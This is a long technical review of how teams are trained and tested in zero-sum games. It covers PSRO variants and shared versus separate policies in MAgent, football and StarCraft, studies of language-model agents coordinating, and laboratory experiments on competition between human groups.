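PSRO, which trains each new team from scratch to avoid local equilibria, did no better here than fictitious self-play. Its teams did attack, but they usually learned one way of attacking that worked against the policies already in the collection. Xu and colleagues argue that PSRO would have to go through all the possible attacks to reach a team equilibrium, and that even this small game has too many. So being stuck on the defensive explains only part of the exploitability in the table.

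The two measures rank the seven methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods differ greatly from one measure to the other. Fictitious self-play is rated 845 points above self-play, enough to win about 99% of games between them. Yet opponents trained to beat fictitious self-play gained 21.21, compared with 28.66 for those trained to beat self-play. A much higher-rated team can therefore be almost as easy to exploit for an opponent trained to beat it.

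### Football without a measure of exploitability

Google Research Football is a physics-based football simulator. Xu and colleagues used its full eleven-a-side game, which lasts 3,000 steps and lets each player choose from 19 actions, such as passing, shooting and sliding. They trained a team by fictitious cross-play for 100 rounds, without recorded games to imitate.

The team won over 94% of its matches against both the simulator's hardest built-in program and Tikick, an earlier agent that learned partly by imitation, with an average goal difference of at least 2.7 against each. Its goal difference against the built-in programs was larger than that of earlier agents at every level. It had never met the medium and hard programs in training, but it came close to the results of teams trained specifically to beat them, which had average goal differences of 5.54 and 3.15 respectively.

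These results can't show how exploitable the team is. Xu and colleagues say that the game is too complex even to estimate this, and that football, like rock-paper-scissors, is not transitive, so team A can beat team B, and B can beat C, yet A can lose to C. For example, a team that always plays Scissors wins every match against teams that always play Paper, no matter how many they play, but loses to any team that always plays Rock.

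The football comparison also has no self-play team with the same amount of training, so it can't separate the benefit of the counter policies from the benefit of large-scale training. One rival was an unreleased PSRO-based agent, so Xu and colleagues copied its scores from the original publication.

Self-play can also produce very strong teams in large games. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, which learned the five-a-side video game Dota 2 by self-play, with some games against its own past versions, and beat the world champions. Self-play teams can therefore be strong against the opponents they are likely to meet, despite the risk of ending at a local equilibrium. However, matches against people don't measure exploitability, since a human team may not find the best joint reply.

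#### Team-PSRO

McAleer and colleagues compared self-play more directly with Team-PSRO, their version of PSRO for teams, in a smaller football game with four trained players per team. Each player could see their own team, the ball and the three nearest opponents, so two opponents were always out of sight.

Both methods trained the players with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for teams. During training, a network called a critic receives every player's observations and estimates how well the game is going. During a match, the players act without the critic, each using only its own observations.

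Team-PSRO beat self-play on Elo rating, on goal difference against the built-in program, and on a measure that compares collections of policies by having each side draw from its own. The version that combines members of different policies did best. The order was the same when players could see the whole pitch. Both methods used the same learning algorithm, so these results are better evidence that training against a collection helps than the eleven-a-side results are. But Team-PSRO was compared only with self-play, because no other method based on game theory could handle a game of this size.

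McAleer and colleagues accept that their method has no practical guarantees. Even with exact best replies, its progress in Kuhn poker eventually stalled. They suggest that where the best joint reply is NP-hard to find, it may be reasonable to aim for a team that a trained opponent can't beat. This target is sensible if real opponents are no better than the training method at finding joint moves. It offers less protection against opponents who can plan together, since they may find moves that separate learners would miss.

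### When every member has the same policy

Team-PSRO shares one network among teammates. This stabilises training and keeps the number of parameters from growing with team size but, as Liu and colleagues point out, it also limits the plans a team can use.

Suppose two teammates receive identical inputs and choose between actions *a* and *b*. A shared policy gives both the same probability *x* of choosing *a*. The first cannot always choose *a* while the second always chooses *b*, because *x* would have to be both 1 and 0. They choose that combination most often when *x* = 1/2, and then only a quarter of the time.

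*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, a 2024 paper by largely the same researchers, describes a version of team rock-paper-scissors in which this stops learning entirely. The team plays Scissors whenever its first member chooses *b*. If the first member chooses *a*, the team plays Rock when the second chooses *a* and Paper when the second chooses *b*.

Suppose Team-PSRO starts with teams that always play Rock. The best reply is Paper, which requires the members to choose differently. With a shared policy, the team plays Paper with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and Scissors with probability 1 − *x*. Its average payoff against Rock is *x*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) = −(1 − *x*)², which is zero when *x* = 1 and negative otherwise, so the best shared reply to Rock is Rock. Team-PSRO therefore keeps playing Rock, although two members with separate policies could beat Rock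 every time.

Ordinary self-play with separate policies gets stuck in Xu and colleagues' version, but in this one it cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back. When the team plays Scissors, the second member's choice has no effect, so that member can drift to *a* without lowering the team's payoff. The first member then gains by switching to *a* as well, which makes the team play Rock. Shared policies do get stuck in this version.

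#### A loss that has nothing to do with randomness

The same paper tests a variant of the four-player game from the first section. Each player chooses action A or action B. Team 1's payoff starts at 1 point and drops by 2 for each of its members who plays B. It rises by 2 if the first member of team 2 plays B, and by 3 if the second does. If team 1's second member is the only player to choose B, team 1 gets 4 points instead.

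At the team equilibrium, team 1's first member always plays the plain action, and its second plays the costly one 40% of the time. On team 2, the first member plays the costly action 60% of the time and the second never does. Team 1 averages 2.2. Only one member of each team randomises, so teammates need different policies but no shared signal.

Team-PSRO can't represent these strategies. It stopped with team 2 always playing the plain actions and both members of team 1 playing the costly action 10% of the time. That is team 1's best reply among shared policies, and it earns 1.05. With separate policies, team 1 could have only its second member play the costly action and get 4 every time. Team 2 has no better reply to team 1's mix, so the exploitability is 4 − 1.05 = 2.95. A version of PSRO with a separate policy for each member reduced the exploitability to below one millionth.

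The limit is looser in games like MAgent Battle, where teammates receive different inputs, so only experiments can show how much sharing costs there.

### Training teammates in turn

Separate policies can represent more plans than a shared one, but they are harder to train. If all the members change at once, each adapts to teammates who no longer behave as they did. Liu and colleagues' method, S-PSRO, trains the members one after another within each PSRO round:

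1. The team plays against the fixed opponents and records the results.
2. The method puts the members in an order, which the later paper draws at random for each update.
3. The first member shifts towards actions that did better than average.
4. Each later member does the same, but gives more weight to recorded games that have become likelier since the earlier members changed.
5. The team returns to step 1 with its new policies.

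The method relies on the fact that the gain from a joint change equals the sum of the members' separate gains, provided each member's gain takes into account the changes made before it. A member can always make no change, for a gain of zero, so the team can't get worse if each step is computed accurately. However, it may not find the best joint change.

Liu and colleagues also aim for something weaker than a full equilibrium. Ten teammates with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions, and a hundred teammates have 10¹⁰⁰, too many to check in either case. They therefore define a restricted equilibrium, in which neither team gains from any deviation in a limited set. The set grows by a fixed number of deviations per teammate. If that number is 100, going from ten teammates to a hundred adds only 9,000 deviations to check. Opponents could still exploit a team playing such an equilibrium if they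 find a profitable deviation outside the set.

#### Larger battles

Liu and colleagues tested three methods in MAgent Battle with teams of up to 16. S-PSRO gives each member a separate policy, Team-PSRO uses a shared one, and their version of plain PSRO trains a single joint policy for the whole team. They then trained several kinds of opponent against each finished team. Each opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the team is, so the table shows the highest estimate. Results are averages over three seeds.

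| Players per team | Joint actions per team | S-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO with a joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,261 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 8.6 × 10⁷ | 20.2 | 23.9 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 13.0 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 13.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

A joint policy works best while the team is small, because it can represent any plan. With three players, the sequential method is the worst of the three methods. By 16 players, there are too many joint actions for the joint policy to explore, and the sequential method is about half as exploitable as the other two. These figures aren't comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who trained their teams and opponents differently.

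Sequentially trained opponents were the strongest in every row. Some of the others did so badly that they gave negative estimates of exploitability. Opponents with a shared policy, for example, scored −10.2 against the 16-player S-PSRO team. True exploitability can't be negative in a symmetric game, since a team can always copy its opponents and break even on average, so those opponents had failed to find a good reply. If Liu and colleagues had used only them, the S-PSRO team would have looked safe, even though sequentially trained opponents could gain 13.4 against it.

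The sequential method may have an advantage in this test because its teams trained against the same kind of opponents as the strongest ones in the evaluation. The later paper reprints the numbers for 6, 12 and 16 players under the name H-PSRO, so they are not a second set of results.

#### StarCraft and five-a-side football

The later paper also tests H-PSRO and Team-PSRO on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which teammates are different types of unit. It reports win rates against teams trained by three other methods: MAPPO with a shared policy; HAPPO, which trains team members in turn; and the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which coordinates them with a sequence model.

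| Team | Method | Wins against MAT | Wins against HAPPO | Wins against MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | H-PSRO | 34% | 56% | 98% |
| | Team-PSRO | 7% | 7% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | H-PSRO | 89% | 72% | 99% |
| | Team-PSRO | 18% | 1% | 100% |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | H-PSRO | 59% | 85% | 100% |
| | Team-PSRO | 20% | 10% | 95% |

Team-PSRO and MAPPO both share one policy among teammates. Team-PSRO won nearly every game against MAPPO but lost most of its games to teams that did not have to share a policy, which is what we would expect if the objection to shared policies is right. Testing it only against MAPPO would have hidden this weakness.

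The paper estimates H-PSRO's exploitability at about zero on all three maps and Team-PSRO's at well above zero, with a gap that grows with team size. The H-PSRO estimate is hard to reconcile with the table. The two sides have identical units, so a team with zero exploitability should at least break even against any opponent, but H-PSRO won only 34% of its games against MAT on the smallest map. Unless many of the other games were draws, the method used to estimate exploitability missed a weakness that MAT could exploit.

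Both papers also report results for five-a-side football, with four trained players and a built-in goalkeeper. The sequential method had a better Elo rating and goal difference than both Team-PSRO and a version that trained separate policies simultaneously. Its players also passed more. As in the eleven-a-side game, these scores come from matches against particular opponents and don't measure exploitability.

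### Drones and newer football simulators

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats forgetting as the main problem with self-play, since an agent that trains only against the latest opponent overfits to it and forgets how to beat earlier ones. As a remedy, it describes prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws opponents from a pool of past versions and favours the harder ones.

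This helps a team leave a local equilibrium only if some policy in the pool already plays the winning joint move. In MAgent Battle, a team that has never attacked together has no past version that did. The fresh teams in fictitious cross-play can add a policy that does.

*R2D-RL* (2026) adds a new training environment by adapting the simulator of the RoboCup 2D robot football competition for reinforcement learning. It calls Google Research Football a milestone for making full matches a standard test.

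### Teams of language models

There is little evidence about competition between teams of language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers games between language-model agents that each pursue their own interests, and benchmarks in which all agents cooperate. Neither type has two teams, so neither can show a coordinated opponent exploiting a team.

The cooperative studies do measure how well copies of a model coordinate. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) gave teams of identical models a shared task without training them for it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a coordination score of 17.5% at the hardest level, nearly the same as the 17.6% scored by agents trained on the task by reinforcement learning for a billion steps.

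In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to settle who would take it without discussing it. Across 8,511 conflicts, five of the seven models agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time. With every model, the team finished on average 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under a fixed rule that favoured the lowest-numbered agent. But two Llama models did worse than a simple greedy method that used no language model.

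*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a contest between teams. It used two teams of two or three agents, all copies of one model. Each agent chose a single action without communicating, and the prompts told the agents that the others were running the same model. The experiment covered 11 open-weight models and left out the study's two frontier models because of the cost.

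Each game was scored by the total reward of both teams. A score of 0 matches the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 is the best possible total, and −1 is the worst. In a true zero-sum game the total never changes, so such games had to be excluded. The games labelled "zero-sum" are hybrids in which the total can vary. The scores therefore measure whether all the agents did well together, not whether one team could exploit the other.

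With two actions, Gemma 4 E4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B did best, scoring up to 0.59. Most of the others fell below the Nash score in several types of game. With three actions, nearly every model fell below it in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner needs to predict only one other choice, while each extra action multiplies the ways a larger team can divide itself.

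In the two-player games, many of the models did well when both players had to choose the same action, but several did very badly when they had to choose different ones. Copies of a model that receive the same prompt are like teammates that share a policy. If they choose separately between two actions, they can't differ more than half the time on average. Giving each copy a number or a role would remove this limit, as it does for a shared network.

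When copies of a model coordinate by reasoning alike, an opponent with access to the same model may be able to predict their choice. If it can, the copies would do better to randomise separately, as a team in matching pennies would if the opponent could see the coin its players were copying. None of these studies tested this, since none had an opponent trying to predict the team.

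## Human groups competing in the laboratory

In most laboratory contests between groups of people, each member pays for their own effort, while the prize depends on what the whole group does. The members' interests overlap but aren't identical, so these groups are not teams in the strict sense. Most of the contests also aren't zero-sum, because both groups can lose money at once. A group can still get stuck in a situation where all its members would gain by changing together but nobody wants to change alone.

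### The minimum-effort game

Economists study coordination failure with the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game. Each member of a group chooses how much effort to make, and the group's result depends on the lowest choice. An airport ground crew is in this position, because the plane can't leave until the slowest person has finished.

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, used a version of the minimum-effort game in which each member chooses an effort from 1 to 7. Each member earns 60 points, plus 20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 times their own effort. Each earns 130 if everyone chooses 7, and 70 if everyone chooses 1. Any outcome in which all members choose the same number is a Nash equilibrium. A member who goes above the others loses 10 points per step, and one who drops below them gains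 10 per step from the lower effort but loses 20 because the group's minimum falls.

Choosing 1 guarantees 70 points. Choosing 7 earns 130 if everyone else does the same, but only 10 if a single member chooses 1. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice only if there is more than a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. That requires each of the others to choose 7 about 89% of the time in a group of seven, and about 95% of the time in a group of sixteen. In a large group, a slight doubt about each person is therefore enough to make members choose 1.

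People do hold back in experiments. In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 play the game repeatedly and told each group its lowest choice after each round. Choices quickly fell to 1, and many later experiments have found the same.

### Adding a rival group

Bornstein and colleagues tested whether a rival would stop this decline. They paired groups of seven students and had them play ten rounds without talking. In the winner-take-all version, the group with the higher minimum earned points as usual and the other group earned nothing. If the minimums were equal, everyone earned half the usual points. In a milder version, both groups earned points as usual and each member of the winning group got a bonus of 100. The groups did not compete in two control versions, but in one of these they could see each other's minimum.

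| Version | Groups | Average effort, round 1 | Average effort, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 12 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bonus for the winner | 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| No competition, other group's minimum visible | 12 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| No competition | 6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

All the groups started at about the same level. Effort then fell by more than half in the groups that didn't compete and barely changed under winner-take-all. Seeing the other group's result made no difference when no money was at stake. The evidence that the bonus raised effort is weaker, because average effort was higher than in the controls only at about the 6% significance level, and the difference in the final minimums was not significant.

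A rival changes the incentives in two ways. Under winner-take-all, choosing 1 no longer guarantees 70 points, because a group with a minimum of 1 can at best tie, for 35 points each. Members of a losing group also earn nothing whatever they choose, so they can raise their effort without reducing their payoff. The minimum rose after 51% of losses under winner-take-all, compared with 20% of the cases in which a control group saw that its minimum was the lower one.

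The low equilibria remain. If everyone in both groups chooses 1, a member who moves to 2 alone drops from 35 points to 30, while a group that moved to 2 together would get 80 each. Some groups in the experiment stayed badly coordinated. In the last round of one session, all seven members of one group chose 7. In the other group, six members chose 7 and one chose 3, so that group earned nothing.

Bornstein and colleagues conclude that competition makes groups more efficient, and suggest that European universities would do better if their funding depended partly on competition. But calculations from the individual choices printed in the paper show that students competing under winner-take-all earned an average of about 51 points each in the last round, compared with 79 in the control groups that could see each other's results. The difference arises because the four losing groups got nothing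 and the four tied groups got half. Even if all twelve competing groups had received full points, they would have averaged only about 84. Their members wasted effort by choosing, on average, about 1.5 above their group's minimum, compared with 0.4 in the controls.

### When better coordination makes both groups poorer

In the minimum-effort game, higher effort creates more points to share, but in many real contests, such as lobbying, effort only changes who gets the prize. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, studied such a contest between two groups of three. Each member of the winning group gets 60 francs (the experiment's currency). A group's chance of winning is its lowest effort divided by the sum of the two groups' lowest efforts, and every player pays for their own effort, win or lose.

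One group always wins, so the six players receive 180 francs in prizes, or 30 each on average. Their average payoff is therefore 30 minus their average effort. The two groups' combined payoff is highest if nobody makes any effort.

A group that acted as one player would choose the effort *x* that maximises 60*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, where *y* is the other group's effort. That effort is √(60*y*) − *y*, and two such groups would each end up at 15, with a payoff of 15. When members choose separately and both groups are at the same level, any level from 0 to 15 is a Nash equilibrium, because a member can lower the group's effort alone but can't raise it alone.

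Suppose both groups are at 8, so that everyone earns 22. A member who goes to 14 alone only raises their own cost and earns 16. If the whole group goes to 14, its members earn about 24 and their opponents about 14. So 8 is a local equilibrium. But if both groups learn to act together, they end up at 15 and earn less than they did at 8.

#### What happened when groups could talk

The experiment ran for 30 periods with the same groups throughout. In some sessions, the members of each group could chat privately for a minute before each choice. In *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015) later added sessions in which only one of the two groups could chat. Each arrangement had eight pairs of groups. The payoffs below exclude the 60 francs that everyone received at the start of each period.

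| Who could chat | Average effort | Group's lowest effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Both groups | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| One group: its members | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| One group: the silent opponents | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |

Chat improved coordination by bringing members' efforts closer to their group's minimum, but it cut earnings almost in half when both groups had it. When only one group could chat, the silent group earned about a third less than it would have against another silent group. Celli and Gatti's result that more communication can't lower what a team can guarantee still holds, but it doesn't cover what two groups earn when both can chat.

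Theory predicts the direction of these changes but not their size. When both groups could chat, they spent well over 15, so any member could have earned slightly more by cutting back. If both groups are at 20, a member who drops to the best reply of about 14.6 earns 10.7 instead of 10. But this lowers the group's chance of winning from 50% to 42%, and many players cared about winning for its own sake. One wrote that the group "might earn 10 francs less" but would have a better chance. Two people who coded the messages found calls to compete harder in about a third of the chats and calls to hold back in about a quarter. Effort was about 6 francs higher after calls to compete harder and about 10 lower after calls to hold back, though people who already meant to spend more may have been more likely to say so.

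Cason and colleagues then had 24 groups play ten periods without chat before voting on whether to open it. A group could chat only if its vote was unanimous. In the first vote 65 of the 72 players were in favour, and in the second 68 were. The researchers compare this choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does at least as well by talking whatever the other does, but both do worse if both talk than if neither does.

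Groups that talked earned more on average than silent groups when their opponents were silent (22.7 versus 18.8), but slightly less when their opponents talked (9.9 versus 12.0). Neither difference is statistically significant. The averages suggest that staying silent against a group that talks may be no worse than talking, so the groups' eagerness to chat probably had other causes. Cason and colleagues suggest a natural liking for conversation, the pleasure of winning and loyalty to the group.

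In the 2012 experiment, chat between the groups had the opposite effect, making the competition less destructive and raising payoffs. Communication within a group can also raise payoffs if effort isn't wasted. In the tournament studied in Sutter and Strassmair's *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, communication within teams raised both effort and payoffs.

#### Later experiments

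*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews the laboratory studies, almost all of which found that people spent more than theory predicts. In some contests where members' efforts are added together, groups spent up to five times the predicted amount, and up to nine times when members could punish those who contributed too little. Individuals competing alone also overspend, but less than groups do. Their median overspending across 30 experiments was 72%.

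Several experiments support the results on weakest-link contests. In an earlier one by Sheremeta, members of the same group learned to match one another's efforts without talking, and almost nobody left the work to others. Later experiments confirmed this and found that most groups cooperate very closely once they can talk.

### When members' rewards differ

The chats worked even though agreements weren't binding. One reason is that a weakest-link contest gives members little incentive to break an agreement. If a group agrees on 15 and the opponents also play 15, a member who drops to 10 saves 5 francs but reduces the chance of winning from 50% to 40%, which lowers their expected winnings by 6 francs. When a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, a member who contributes less keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the group's loss, so an agreement can be harder to keep.

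Members of the same group can also gain different amounts from winning. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, gave one "strong" member of each group a higher value for the prize than the other two "weak" members. When efforts added up, or when only the best effort counted, the weak members tended to leave the work to the strong one, who sometimes earned less as a result. In weakest-link contests, strong and weak members made similar efforts. Bhattacharya and Rampal (2023), in *Contests Within and Between Groups*, studied groups whose members first compete among themselves for a larger share of any later prize. In their model, the members who lose this first round put in less effort against the other group.

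Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, gives a general theory for a team whose members have different payoffs and face one opponent. The usual approach is to ignore the differences and maximise the team's total. Zhang shows how this can fail with the game of chicken. Each of two teammates either dares or gives way. If both give way, each gets 6. If one dares, that member gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0. (The opponent has one action that is always better for them, so it plays no real part in the example.)

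The total payoff is highest, at 12, when both members give way, so a planner who looks only at the total would recommend this. But each member would rather dare if the other gives way, because they would get 7 instead of 6, and if both dare they get nothing.

Zhang's solution, the co-opetition equilibrium, adds a condition to the usual ones. The opponent plays a best reply to the team's joint strategy, and each member must also want to follow the instruction they receive. In the example, a trusted mediator can do the following:

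1. With probability 1/2, tell both members to give way.
2. With probability 1/4 each, tell one member to dare and the other to give way.
3. Tell each member only their own instruction.

A member told to dare knows that the other will give way, so daring earns 7 and giving way would earn 6. A member told to give way knows that the other will give way too two times in three. Giving way then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so the member has no reason to disobey. The team's total payoff averages 10.5, compared with about 9.3 in the best equilibrium when the members randomise separately.

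Each team member must see only their own instructions, because a member who knew the other was going to give way would dare. Teammates with identical rewards don't have this problem, so a coin they can both see is enough in matching pennies.

The computation is also harder when teammates have different rewards. When their rewards are identical and they share randomness, a linear program quickly finds their best plan against one opponent in a game without hidden information. Zhang proves that finding any co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding the best one is NP-hard, even with two teammates, one opponent and payoffs that always sum to zero. The proof takes any two-player game and adds a teammate who has only one action and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' payoffs. The new game is zero-sum but as hard to solve as the original.

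The difficulty disappears, and the team can act as one player, if each member's gain from a deviation is always a fixed multiple of the team's gain. An example is a team in which one member always gets 70% of the payoff and the other 30%. Groups whose members pay for their own effort don't meet this condition. In the contest studied by Cason and colleagues, a member who lowers the group's minimum effort reduces the chance that each of the three members wins 60 francs, but saves only the cost of their own effort.

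### A strictly zero-sum test

The results for costly contests don't carry over directly to zero-sum ones. If effort cost nothing and the group with the higher minimum took a fixed prize from the other, no member could lose by choosing 7. The coordination problem would disappear, along with the risk that both groups end up poorer. Coordination is difficult in a zero-sum contest only if teammates must match or complement one another in some other way, for instance while staying unpredictable to their opponents.

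In some costly contests, the group that makes more effort is certain to win, rather than just more likely to. Any fixed effort is then easy to beat or wasteful, so groups have to randomise. Sheremeta notes that members then need to correlate their efforts, and that their behaviour in the laboratory is hard to interpret if they have no way to do so. By contrast, a group in the contest of Cason and colleagues can settle on one effort level, so its members don't need a shared secret source of randomness to defend themselves.

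*An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998) reports an experiment in which people played three-player matching pennies. Blue, Red and White each chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, Blue and Red got $7.50 each. Otherwise White got $15. The players sat at separate computers and didn't know who the others were. Before choosing, they could exchange messages for 15 minutes, using a private channel for each pair and a channel that all three could see.

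Blue and Red chose the same shape in 59 of the 69 games and won 31 (45%) of the 69. In the equilibrium where each randomises separately with a fair coin, they would match half the time and win a quarter of the games. Moreno and Wooders reject that equilibrium statistically. The pair's winning rate isn't significantly different from the 50% that perfect coordination can guarantee.

The remaining gap comes mostly from the ten games in which the partners failed to match. When they did match, White guessed no better than chance, choosing the same shape in 31 of 59 games. So the partners had used the private channel to agree on a shape without giving it away. The whole improvement came at White's expense. White earned about $8.26 per game on average, instead of the $11.25 it would have earned if the players had randomised separately. No money was wasted, unlike in the contests with costly effort.

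Every pair could talk, so the experiment had no silent pairs for comparison. The 25% baseline is the theoretical figure for independent play, and silent pairs might have done better or worse. In the 59 games in which the partners matched, they chose the circle 33 times, which is close enough to even that White had little to exploit. But each person played only once, and an opponent who met the same pair many times might have learned its habits.
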